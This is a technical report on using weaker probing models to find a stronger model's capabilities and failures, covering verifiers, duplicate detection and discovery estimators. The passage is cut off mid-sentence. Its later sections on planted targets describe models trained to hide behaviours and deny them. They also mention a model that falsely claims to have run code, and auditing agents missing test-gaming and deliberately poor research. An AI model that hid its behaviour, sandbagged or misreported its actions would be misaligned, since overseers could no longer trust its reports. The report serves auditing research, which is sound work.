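# Extending what a weak probing model can discover: search, tools, composed tasks and mixed pools of models and experts

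## What a probing model does and where its own ability limits it

Capability probing means finding out what an AI model can and cannot do. Most evaluators rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that people write in advance, and on whatever users happen to discover. Neither covers what nobody thought to ask about, so researchers have begun to use another model to invent the tasks. This model, the *prober*, proposes tasks and interprets the results. The *subject* is the model being tested, and it attempts the tasks. A program records each task and its result in an *archive*, which grows as the probing goes on.

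Some people have to use a prober weaker than the subject, such as outside evaluators who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Developers' private models may be even further ahead. How much a prober's weakness matters depends on which parts of the work it has to do from its own knowledge, so it helps to look at each part separately.

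### One pass through the loop

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, set out the process in a form simple enough to follow step by step. They seeded the archive with trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. Each pass through the loop, which they call a generation, then runs roughly like this:

1. The prober reads a sample of the archive: the full code of one earlier task that the subject passed, plus short summaries of others.
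2. It proposes a "task family" as a short piece of Python. The code holds two specific tasks, the instructions that the subject will read, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prober then has up to five rounds of revision. In each round it sees how the subject fared on the draft, so it can repair bugs and adjust the difficulty.
3. A novelty filter compares the task with the archive. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts land close together, finds the five nearest earlier tasks. GPT-4o reads the newcomer beside them and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If not, the loop discards it.
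4. The subject attempts the surviving task five times, reasoning step by step before it answers.
5. The prober's code scores the answer directly where only one answer is right. For a short story or a legal argument, the code calls GPT-4o as a judge, which reads the instructions and the response and returns yes or no. The pass mark is 60%.
6. The task goes into the archive, as a capability if the subject solves it consistently and as a failure if it fails consistently. Later generations can build on it.

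The subject only attempts the tasks. The probing model writes each task and the code that marks it, decides whether the task is new and, for open-ended work, grades the answer. If the probing model is weak, it can do any of these steps badly.

### What one run found

In their basic run, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in both roles for 5,000 generations. The filter kept 1,330 tasks, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 25 groups ranging from logic puzzles and debugging to contract drafting and recipes. The run cost $450, or about 9 cents per generation and 34 cents per task kept.

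Told to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 (the answer is 12), yet it solved a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, the puzzle about neighbors, houses and pets. The automated scoring gave it 80% or better in 21 of the 25 groups, including 100% in legal drafting, recipes, dialogue and metaphor. Only advanced mathematics came close to an even split, at 55%. Pass rates alone don't show whether GPT-4o really was that good at contracts, or whether the prober could not think of a contract task it would fail and the judge accepted its answers too easily.

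To check the automated parts, the researchers paid people online to review a sample. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the subject's answers agreed with the automated scoring at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of the scorer's passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that the scorer also passed, and a perfect match is 1. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, and the scorer slightly favoured passing answers. The human verdicts on those very difficult tasks may also be unreliable, since participants had at most two minutes per task.

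All the models in these experiments are long outdated. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 models set puzzles for one another, and GPT-4o finished last. The method remains more useful than the numerical results. A larger limitation for this report is that Lu and colleagues never tested a clearly weaker prober on a stronger subject. GPT-4o probed itself and the much smaller Llama3-8B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probed GPT-4o.

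### Where weakness can bind

A prober can set a task too easy to reveal anything, produce a good task but not the right answer to it, or obtain a correct result but fail to identify it as important. These failures need different remedies, and a tool that fixes one may not help with the others.

The first limit is the difficulty of the questions a prober can ask. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked two models of about 3 billion and 27 billion parameters for the remainder when 2023<sup>2023</sup> is divided by 100. This opening question looks like a competition problem, but both models correctly answered 67, and Gemini moved on to harder questions. A prober that had no harder questions to ask would have learned only that both models can handle remainders.

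When a probing model doesn't know the answer to a task, the resulting errors are harder to notice. Lu and colleagues found that the judge sometimes failed correct answers. For the quadratic equation 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, GPT-4o gave the correct solutions, 1 and −2.5, and the judge marked them wrong. The judge also passed wrong answers. One task that the study presents as a success asks for the shape of an object from three flat views. The side view is 5 units tall, including a triangular top 3 units high. GPT-4o described a square pyramid measuring 3 units from base to apex and 5 units in total, which is impossible because those are the same measurement. A block 2 units high with a pyramid on top would fit the side view. The archive lists the answer as a surprising feat of spatial reasoning. Results across tasks suggest the same problem more broadly. As tasks got harder by people's estimates,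 the success rate that people awarded fell steeply, while the automated judge's pass rate hardly changed.

Models are worse at marking solutions to problems they cannot solve themselves. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), GPT-5 had to find the earliest wrong step in written solutions to grade-school word problems. It succeeded on 50.2% of the problems it could solve and 16.1% of those it could not. For GPT-4 the figures were 48.6% and 6.6%. This is an association, and some problems may be hard to solve and to mark for the same reason, but a weak probing model is at a disadvantage either way. *ProbeLLM* (2026) lists incorrect answer keys and ambiguous prompts among the things that evaluators can mistake for real failures of the model being tested.

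Suppose a strong subject answers 95% of a prober's questions correctly, the prober's answer key is right 80% of the time, and the two err independently. The subject is right and the key is wrong in 19% of cases, while the subject is wrong in only 5%, so nearly four in five apparent failures are the prober's own mistakes. With a key that is right 99% of the time, that share drops to about one in six. A gap in ability therefore means that the subject makes fewer real errors to find and the prober reports more false ones, which make the real ones harder to spot.

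Recognizing that a result matters is harder to assess, because there is no answer key. To pick out the surprising results after their run, Lu and colleagues asked the model to predict which ones people would find surprising. It sometimes flagged trivial successes and missed failures that surprised the researchers. The survey participants called about 37% of the tasks surprising, far too many for a filter. The researchers then chose by hand, and even their selection is debatable, since it includes a three-by-three magic square, a puzzle whose solution is in many books.

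Evidence from programming and mathematics supports this. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of model-written programming contest problems by OpenAI's o3 and by expert competitors. The ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that models agreed fairly well with people about which human-written mathematics problems are interesting. On model-written problems, the best model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.336, too weak in that sample to distinguish from chance. Neither result transfers directly, because an interesting problem is not the same as an important fact about a subject. But a prober's archive consists entirely of model-written tasks, and the models' judgments in these studies were poorest on model-written problems.

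### Measuring the ability to set a hard enough question

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on difficulty. It introduces an environment that scores a model on the questions it asks. This model, the asker, plays the prober's part and must write a mathematics question that exactly one of two other models, the boundary solvers, answers correctly.

Two solvers are necessary because one would make the asker's job trivial. The asker could make a single solver fail with an impossible question, or succeed with one like 2 + 2. With two solvers, it has to find a question that one can answer and the other cannot. The asker gets four probing rounds before it writes its final question. In each round, it poses a question to both solvers and sees their answers, along with a short summary of how each solver approached the question.

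A separate cross-check solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is used to judge which solvers answered the final question correctly. It works through the question three times independently. If its three answers disagree, the session earns no credit. This excludes ambiguous questions, which occur in at most 1% of sessions for any asker. If the three answers agree, a solver counts as correct when it gives the same answer.

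The benchmark draws its boundary solvers from a set of 20 models: 17 open-weight models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and three of Google's smaller Gemini Flash models. These form 190 pairs, and each asker has ten sessions with every pair, or 1,900 in total.

The remainder problem comes from one of these sessions. Both solvers got it right, along with the number sequence problem the asker tried next. The asker then asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C do not contain "AB". The larger model gave 2,584, which is correct, and the smaller gave 1,393. A dice problem in the last probing round did not separate the two models. For its final question, the asker returned to the counting problem, this time with four letters and strings of length six. The larger model found 2,911 and the smaller 2,397, and the session counted as a success.

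Five askers took the full test:

| Asker | Thinking setting | Sessions with a well-placed question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | low | 25.2% |

As the success rate falls down the table, the share of questions that both solvers answer correctly rises, so weak askers mostly fail by asking questions that are too easy. Pratt and colleagues had each asker write one set of questions for a pair of small models and another for a pair of strong ones, then gave both sets to an independent small model and counted its failures. That model failed much more often on the questions frontier askers wrote for the strong pair than on those they wrote for the small pair. The less capable askers' two sets were about equally hard, so these askers failed to write harder questions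 for a stronger target.

The ranking in the table is less reliable than the overall pattern because there were only five askers, they wrote only mathematics, and they ran at different thinking settings. A 27-billion-parameter model with thinking switched off tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort, but this does not show that the two are equally able. Regrading every session with Claude Opus 5 changed no rate by more than 0.6 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged, so the results do not seem to depend much on the use of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best asker, as the cross-check solver.

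The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions without any probing rounds and tried each one on all 190 pairs. Only 16.3% of the outcomes were well placed, and 81.7% were too easy, so even a strong model writes easy questions when it knows nothing about its target. The much weaker Qwen3.5-4B did better after observing the solvers four times. The two conditions are not perfectly comparable, because the 50 questions had to serve every pair, but the gap suggests that watching the target respond helps at least as much as a large advantage in ability.

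### Does a good question take more skill than its answer?

Pratt and colleagues argue from their setup that a model can consistently place questions at a given level of ability only if its own ability exceeds that level. If they are right, a weak prober can never reliably reach a strong subject's limits.

They concede that one can know a problem is too hard for somebody without being able to solve it, as with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when they wrote. They reply that a two-sided target closes this loophole, because to write a question that is too hard for one solver but not for another, the asker has to gauge how hard it is, and so must understand the path to the solution.

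But the scoring never tests whether the asker understands that path. The asker drafts a solution in private, and nobody checks it, as the researchers explain in an appendix. The probing rounds also let the asker find a good question without being able to solve it. If it sees two different answers to the same question, it has probably found one that separates the pair, whether or not it knows which answer is right. The instructions allow it to reuse that question as its final one, and in the session with the letter strings, the final question was a close variant of one that had already worked. The asker needs skill to think up candidate questions, but it can do much of the rest by trial and observation.

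That route is more limited when there is only one subject. There is no second solver to disagree with it, so a prober that cannot work out the answer may not detect that the subject has failed. Finding difficult questions then again requires knowing their answers.

Henniger and Poesia provide an independent test with stricter rules. In their duels, the proposer writes a puzzle as a Python function, and the solver must find an input that makes the function return true. The proposer must also supply a working solution or lose the round. Across the 18 models, those that were better at solving also tended to be better at proposing, with a correlation of 0.81. Proposers failed to win 83.7% of rounds, but this is weak evidence that proposing is harder than solving, because a proposer fails whenever the solver succeeds.

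The exceptions show that success as a proposer depends on more than the ability to solve puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it faced but won only 1.8% of its rounds as proposer, while Grok 4 Fast solved fewer (62.0%) and won 6.0%. GPT-5.4 mini ranked tenth as a solver and fifth as a proposer.

Training experiments support that reading. In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume a "generator capacity ceiling", meaning that a model struggles to write questions much harder than those it can reliably reason about. They had models make simple questions harder over as many as eight rounds, stopping when a question became unsolvable or got no harder. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, the Qwen3 family rose from 25.8 at 0.6 billion parameters to 54.8 at 32 billion, with little change among the middle sizes. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven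 Error Analysis* (2026) also notes that larger or more capable models tend to write harder problems. When Peng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write hard, solvable questions, it scored 58.5, higher than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. A model also checked whether the questions were solvable, so some of that difficulty may come from broken questions. People who examined the training corpus the system later produced found a little over 82% of it solvable.

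Pratt and colleagues ran a training experiment that is evidence against their strongest claim. They trained Qwen3.5-4B only on asking, using boundary solvers no better at mathematics than it was. Its rate of well-placed questions rose in all three training runs, and its own accuracy on 550 competition problems rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points. The researchers stress that this gain in accuracy is real, and it seems to be, but it is small. The model learned to place questions better without becoming much better at solving them.

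Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a prober's own problem-solving ability is not a hard limit on the questions it can ask. Their system accepts a new programming problem only if a fast solution agrees with a slow brute-force program on every test case, so the evidence that a problem is solvable does not depend on the model's judgment alone. About 4.2% of the problems it generated, or roughly one in 24, were solvable but beyond the model that wrote them. That yield is low, and it comes from a field where programs can easily check answers. At about ten cents a try, the same rate would be workable for a weak prober, provided that something other than the prober can identify those problems.

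## How to tell wider discovery from more output

If one in 24 of a prober's attempts produces a usable problem, doubling the attempts will roughly double the number of usable problems, but the extra ones may test only what the first ones tested. *Volume* is the number of tasks or findings a prober produces, whether or not they are distinct or correct. A *discovery* is a capability or failure of the subject that differs from those in the archive and that a check has confirmed. A prober's *reach* is the set of discoveries it has a non-negligible chance of making within its budget. A strategy can greatly increase volume without extending reach.

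### A matched comparison

To separate the two, an evaluator can compare the prober with and without the strategy at a matched budget, so that every arm of the comparison gets the same money, compute or expert time:

1. Fix the budget before any run starts.
2. Give the unaided prober the whole budget. Its discoveries are the baseline.
3. Add one strategy and run the prober again, charging the strategy's own costs to the same budget.
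4. Merge duplicates in every arm, going by what a task tests and not by its wording.
5. Verify each finding that remains.
6. Count the discoveries that the baseline did not make.

When budgets don't match, it is usually because some usage wasn't counted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) capped its investigating agent at 25,000 tokens (word fragments) but did not count tool output, so an agent with an extra tool could take in more text on the same nominal budget. Counting everything each arm uses, including calls to helper models and to the checker, reveals the difference.

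The subject's limits must also match. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) compared 300 pairs of outputs from a DeepSeek model on mathematics problems. One type of failure occurred five times when the model could write at most 2,048 tokens and never when it could write 8,192. A prober that reported this failure would have found an effect of the token limit. Rerunning each reported failure with a higher limit catches such cases.

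A baseline is too weak if the unaided prober gets only its usual allowance while the prober using the strategy gets that allowance plus whatever the strategy uses. A single baseline run can also mislead, because what a prober finds depends partly on chance. Lu and colleagues got similar collections of tasks from repeated runs, but such collections can still differ in their rare items, which matter most here. If a second baseline run finds 12 things the first run missed, a strategy that also finds 12 things the first run missed has done no better than a rerun.

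Researchers who add two strategies at once can't tell which of them helped, and one may even cancel the other's gain. A lower total can also hide a gain on a particular behavior. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries from Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, yet it identified one hidden behavior in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. Conversely, a large collection can add almost nothing new. *SkillEval* (2026) sorted the questions in several benchmarks by the skills they require and found that one reasoning benchmark, BBH, covers 42 skills, all but one of which the other benchmarks also cover. The useful figure is therefore the *overlap*, the share of discoveries that two probers or strategies have in common, rather than the size of either list.

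### Deciding when two findings are the same

Many systems treat a task as new if its text embedding lies far from the embeddings of earlier tasks. That distance reflects how differently the texts read, so these systems can mistake a reworded task for a new one, or overlook a task that is worded like an earlier one but tests something else.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues ran into this problem in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), when they searched training data for disguised copies of benchmark questions. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark question. In one example, the benchmark task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the standard solution keeps a stack of items still to be processed. A training document does the same job with a function that calls itself. The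 two programs share little text, but anyone who has learned to write one can write the other.

Among the pairs of programming problems with an embedding similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), only 60% to 85% were real duplicates, so merging every pair above that threshold would combine many tasks that test different things. The filters that developers use to clean training data missed most duplicates, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the confirmed ones. These rates may differ for a prober's archive. An evaluator can test a filter by rewording some archived tasks without changing what they require. A filter that accepts the reworded versions as new is measuring differences in wording.

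Even a crude filter shows that output can grow much faster than the number of distinct ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had a model write 4,000 research ideas on each topic and discarded any with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one. About 200 remained, and the share of new ideas kept falling as the run went on. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) used the same system to write 500 ideas per topic and kept 138. Generating eight times as many ideas therefore produced about 45% more distinct ones.

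Some of the survivors were not new either. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents, most of them from this system. The experts found that 24% of the documents copied or borrowed heavily from existing papers, whose authors confirmed it. The worst cases had passed an automated check in which a model compared each document with similar papers. In the 2024 study, experts who weren't asked to look for copying had rated the system's ideas as more novel than people's. People who review an archive should likewise be asked to look for duplicates, which is different from rating how novel each task seems.

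A single diversity score is a poor substitute for this work. Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 such scores in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), using datasets in which they varied the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories lay. The most widely used score, the average distance between pairs of items, did worse than several alternatives on all three. One reason is that it may hardly rise when the number of categories grows. If tasks fall into ten equally large groups, with a distance of 0 within a group and 1 between groups, two tasks picked at random come from different groups 90% of the time, so the average distance is 0.90. With fifty groups, it is only 0.98.

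Counting clusters of findings comes closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but the count can grow with the number of findings. *ProbeLLM* found that the number of failure clusters rose with the subject's error rate, with a correlation of 0.864, and takes this to mean that weaker subjects fail in more varied ways. The clustering algorithm may also form more clusters because it has more failures to divide. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that final counts do not show how discovery grows, which requires counting the kinds of failure in samples of increasing size. Suppose that a strategy yields 400 findings of 40 kinds and the baseline yields 100 findings of 25 kinds. If random samples of 100 of the strategy's findings also contain about 25 kinds, the strategy has mainly reduced the effort per finding, and a baseline with a larger budget might find as many kinds.

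### How false findings crowd out real ones

The fifth step depends on a *verifier*, which is a program, proof checker, simulator or measurement that decides whether an answer is correct. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows how accurate the verifier has to be. Its model covers any system that generates candidates, checks them and keeps those that pass.

Each proposal is a new valid finding with probability *M*, a repeat of a valid finding already in the archive with probability *A*, or an invalid finding with probability *U*, where *M* + *A* + *U* = 1. An apparent failure that comes from a wrong answer key, for example, is invalid. The verifier accepts a new valid finding with probability *r* and an invalid one with probability *d*.

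In a batch of *N* proposals, the verifier accepts about *NrM* new valid findings, as long as the same new finding rarely turns up twice in the batch. It also accepts about *NdU* invalid ones. Repeats add nothing new, so the invalid share of the newly accepted items is

*NdU* / (*NrM* + *NdU*) = *dU* / (*rM* + *dU*).

The batch size cancels out, which means that a larger batch does not improve the mix.

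Suppose that half of all proposals are invalid (*U* = 0.5) and that the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of those (*d* = 0.01) and correctly accepts 90% of the valid ones (*r* = 0.9). When one proposal in a hundred is new and valid (*M* = 0.01), the invalid share is 0.005 / (0.009 + 0.005), or 36%. Once the prober has made the easy discoveries and *M* has fallen to 0.001, the share is 0.005 / (0.0009 + 0.005), or about 85%. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases and accepts 50 false findings per 10,000 proposals, but the number of real ones it accepts falls from 90 to 9.

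These errors distort the comparison because a false finding usually looks new. A broken question seldom matches anything on the baseline's list, so it counts as a new discovery. A strategy can then appear to widen discovery because it produces more unusual mistakes.

Rearranging the formula shows that the invalid share stays at or below *f* only if *d* is no higher than *rMf* / (*U*(1 − *f*)). With the same *U* and *r*, a 10% limit on the invalid share requires *d* to be at most 0.2% when *M* is 0.01 and 0.02% when *M* is 0.001. Showing that a verifier's error rate is this low takes a lot of testing. If the verifier rejects all of 300 items known to be invalid, one can be 95% confident only that *d* is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that *d* is below 0.02% takes about 15,000 such items, all rejected.

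Checking the supposedly new findings a second time is often more practical. If two verifiers with these error rates make independent errors and a finding must pass both, the invalid share in the harder case falls from 85% to about 6%. The second check helps much less if both verifiers are models that misread the question in the same way.

The formula counts every accepted invalid item separately. If a prober keeps making the same mistake, merging duplicates removes most of the copies, so the true share of invalid items is lower than the formula gives. But a false finding can do further damage in a loop like the one Lu and colleagues built, because the prober may base later tasks on it.

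### Planted targets

Merging and verifying cannot show what a prober has missed. To measure this, researchers use *planted targets*, subjects they have given a known hidden behavior or ability. Because they know what is there, they can score how often a prober finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, released 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviors and then trained not to admit to it.

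The answer key can be wrong, since training does not always produce the intended behavior. A prober that finds nothing in a model that never acquired the behavior has made no error. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened the smaller *AuditBench* models before using them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They checked how clearly each model showed its documented behavior compared with the original model, and they worked with seven.

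A planted target also needs a control, which is a matching model without the hidden behavior. Kane and colleagues trained five such pairs and tried ten known attacks on all ten models. A judge saw the hidden behavior about as often in the controls as in the planted models. Anyone who had tested only the planted models could have counted some of those results as successes. Controls also expose guessing. In *AuditBench* the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right, so it could score some points with a standard list of suspicions. A control would reveal this because the agent would report the same list for it.

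The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how hard it is to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviors and found traces of the planting in their internal activity, even while they processed unrelated text. The study concludes that these traces are artificially strong, more so than those left by ordinary training. A prober with access to a model's internals may therefore do better on planted behaviors than on natural ones.

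Damage from the training can have the opposite effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a released model that follows a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. It was trained on one-word answers, and it gives no reason when an investigator asks it to explain a decision. They recommend checking that the behavior appears with its trigger and not without it, that the model has kept its general abilities, and that its outputs and internal activity still resemble those of the original model.

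Even a well-made target tests only for the misbehavior its planter chose to include. A prober can score well because it looks for the kinds of misbehavior the planter thought of, and it gets no credit for finding a real failure that is not on the answer key. A high score is therefore good evidence that a prober can find the kinds of failure people already suspect, but weak evidence that it can find unexpected ones, which are the reason for using a prober.

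Testing with natural behaviors, which nobody planted, avoids part of this problem if a larger search has already found them. Kane and colleagues used one from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The behavior did not appear on their own test prompts, but an earlier large-scale prompt search had found it. The answer key is still limited to what that earlier search could reach.

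### Estimating what is still unseen

Statisticians have long had a method for estimating what a search has missed. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find on a return trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes this question from two others that people often confuse with it: how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species, and how many species exist in total.

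The Good–Turing estimator approximates the chance that the next observation, such as the next butterfly, is of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. For example, a prober's 115 confirmed findings might fall into 60 kinds, of which 30 appeared once, 15 twice, 8 three times, 4 four times and 3 five times. The chance that the next finding is of a new kind would then be about 30/115, or 26%.

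The related Good–Toulmin estimator forecasts the return trip by alternately adding and subtracting these counts. Another 115 findings should bring about 30 − 15 + 8 − 4 + 3 = 22 new kinds. This works for a second search up to about as long as the first. Eriksson explains that for longer searches the errors grow too large for the estimator to be usable. Smoothed versions extend the range somewhat, but forecasts far ahead require an assumption about how common the rare kinds are.

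Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version to language models. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematics databases, counting names that led to the same page as one theorem. They used the number of times each theorem appeared to estimate how many more would turn up in a hundred times as much output. GPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

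When Li and colleagues held back part of the data, their estimates closely matched the number of theorems that appeared only in the held-back part. But that test extrapolated by at most three times the observed data, so it gives little support to totals extrapolated by a hundred times. The totals also changed with the prompt. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters named 1,035 theorems, more than GPT-4o, which suggests that the count reflects how varied a model's answers are as well as what it knows. Applied to a prober, the method estimates what that prober would eventually produce with a given prompt, not everything there is to find in the subject.

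Probing also fits poorly with the assumptions behind these estimators. One good idea often leads to several similar findings, just as butterflies of one species turn up together. Eriksson treats each day's catch as the unit, and a prober can similarly count the separate runs in which a kind appears. The estimators also assume that the chance of finding each kind stays about the same throughout. *STADS* (2018), which applied the estimators to automated software testing, warns that a search guided by its own results can violate this assumption, as when a prober reads its archive before each proposal.

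Avestimehr and colleagues have a more basic objection to using Good–Turing as a measure of progress. The estimator gives only the chance that the next proposal will differ from the others in the same batch. If a prober makes 100 proposals and no two are alike, the estimate is 100%, even if all of them are invalid or already in the archive from earlier runs. Measuring what remains to be discovered requires *M*, the probability that a proposal is both valid and new to the archive.

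One recommendation is to measure *M* directly by drawing a fresh batch of proposals, verifying each one, comparing it with the archive and calculating the share that are both valid and new. Three successes in 300 proposals give an estimate of 1%, with a plausible range from about 0.2% to 3%. The estimate needs updating as the archive grows. A value near zero means this prober has little left to find, but a different prober might still find plenty.

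The overlap between two probers' discoveries gives another estimate, through a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of a population by marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one prober makes 60 discoveries, another makes 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first prober found 20 of the second's 50, or 40%. If the second prober's list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, the first has found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 60/0.4 = 150. Together the two have made 90 distinct discoveries, which leaves about 60 to find. Because the overlap is so small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 110 to 190 through chance alone.

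Capture-recapture is only accurate if the overlap is measured accurately. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent was told to estimate the size of a collection by this method, because copies of the same content inflate a simple count. It named the method but never measured the overlap. On a second attempt, with a critic's notes, it got closer but still overestimated. Missed matches and unverified false findings also push the estimate up. If an evaluator misses 5 of the 20 matches in the example, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. If ten findings on each list are false and none of those match, the correct estimate is 50 × 40/20 = 100 instead of 150.

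Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the subject has 300 failures, and both probers can find only the same 150. Their lists can still overlap by 20, and the estimate is still 150, because the other 150 failures appear in neither list. The estimate is also too low, though less severely, whenever the same failures are easy for both probers, since their lists then overlap more than chance would predict. Two models from the same developer, with similar training data, are likely to have this problem.

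## Searching longer with the same model

Shared blind spots are at their worst when the second prober is just the first one run again. Yet a longer run is the easiest way to strengthen a prober, because it needs no new tools, models or people. There are four main ways to spend the extra budget:

| Method | How it works | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent resampling | The prober gets the same prompt every time and sees none of its earlier attempts | Many repeats, which someone has to merge | A quick first survey, since all the attempts can run at once |
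| Archive with a novelty filter | The prober sees some earlier tasks, and a filter discards near-copies | An extra check on every proposal | A broad survey with a long run |
| Evolutionary variation | The prober alters promising earlier tasks, and the best results become the next ones to alter | Each round has to wait for the last, and the search tends to narrow | Problems with a score that shows when a task is getting closer to the goal |
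| Parallel investigations | Several agents study the subject separately, and another agent or a person merges their reports | A full investigation per agent, plus the merging | Findings that take many steps, where one wrong guess can waste a run |

Real systems often combine these approaches. For instance, Lu and colleagues built a loop that filters for novelty but also shows the prober the full code of one earlier task, which encourages variations on that task.

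### Why each discovery costs more than the last

Avestimehr and colleagues worked out how quickly repeated sampling turns up distinct discoveries. They rank the possible discoveries from the one the prober is most likely to produce to the one it is least likely to produce. They then assume that the chance of hitting the *j*-th falls in proportion to *j*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* is a number greater than 1. If *a* is 2, the tenth discovery on the list is 100 times less likely to come up than the first. The growth rate follows in four steps:

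1. In *S* samples, the prober produces the *j*-th discovery about *cS*/*j*<sup>*a*</sup> times on average, where *c* is a constant.
2. It has probably found the discoveries for which this average is at least 1, which are those with *j* no greater than (*cS*)<sup>1/*a*</sup>.
3. It also hits some rarer ones by luck, but their expected number grows at the same rate.
4. The number of distinct discoveries therefore grows in proportion to *S*<sup>1/*a*</sup>.

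With 100 times the samples, a prober makes about 10 times as many discoveries if *a* is 2, and about 22 times as many if *a* is 1.5. Doubling the number of discoveries takes four times the samples if *a* is 2 and 2.8 times if *a* is 1.5. At *a* = 2, the next discovery takes about twice as many samples as the average discovery so far, so the average understates how many samples are needed to continue.

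*S* counts only valid proposals that the verifier accepts. The rule applies to raw samples only if the share that are valid and accepted does not fall as the search continues, and it may well fall when a weak prober tries to propose harder tasks. The exponent also describes how concentrated the prober's output is, so a different prompt could change it.

An evaluator can estimate *a* from a run's records. If the rule holds, the share of recent proposals that are new, divided by the share that were new over the whole run, equals 1/*a*. In the main run by Lu and colleagues, the filter kept 26.6% of proposals overall and about 20% near the end, so *a* is about 1.3, and a run 100 times as long would yield roughly 32 times as many tasks. The research-idea generator in the previous section did far worse. Eight times as many attempts produced only about 45% more distinct ideas, so *a* is about 5.6,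 and 100 times as many attempts would little more than double the number of ideas. These estimates are rough. The two systems worked on different problems and tested for novelty in different ways, and a more lenient test makes *a* look smaller.

### What more samples cannot reach

The rule covers only discoveries that the prober has some chance of making. A generator's *support* is the set of things it can produce. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that if nothing in the loop enlarges the prober's initial support, the archive can never contain a valid finding from outside it. They call this the exploration barrier. For example, if a prober never proposes tasks in a certain language, no number of rounds will uncover the subject's failures in that language.

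A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the barrier hardly matters if taken literally. The practical limit is the *effective support*, which is like a prober's reach but also includes proposals that don't prove to be discoveries. In a run of 5,000 attempts, a task that the prober proposes once in 5,000 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing, while one it proposes once in 5 million has a 0.1% chance. At the 9 cents per generation that Lu and colleagues paid, seeing the rarer task once would cost about $450,000 on average.

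A very small chance of finding a behavior is hard to distinguish from no chance at all. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025) summarizes tests of an agent that Anthropic built to investigate other models. The agent was run 50 times on each of ten planted behaviors. It failed to identify two of them, which were writing code that games its tests and deliberately doing poor research. If all 50 runs failed on a behavior, we can be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success per run is below about 6%. A few hundred more runs might find the behavior, or they might all fail too.

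### How feedback can lock the search in

Independent resampling does not change the prober's chance of making a given discovery on each attempt, but feeding accepted findings back into the prober can lower that chance for some discoveries.

Avestimehr and colleagues describe the feedback as a score that raises the probability of whatever resembles the accepted findings. If an accepted finding scores higher than an undiscovered one in every round, its advantage compounds. Suppose the first round has a 1% chance of finding a particular failure. If that chance stays at 1%, the prober will almost certainly find the failure eventually. But if the chance shrinks by a tenth each round, the chances add up to only 10% even over unlimited rounds, so the prober has at least a 90% chance of never finding a failure it could have found at the start.

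Their remedy is *anchoring*, which pulls the prober back toward a fixed base in each round. The base could be the original model before any feedback. The probability of producing an item *x* in the next round is proportional to

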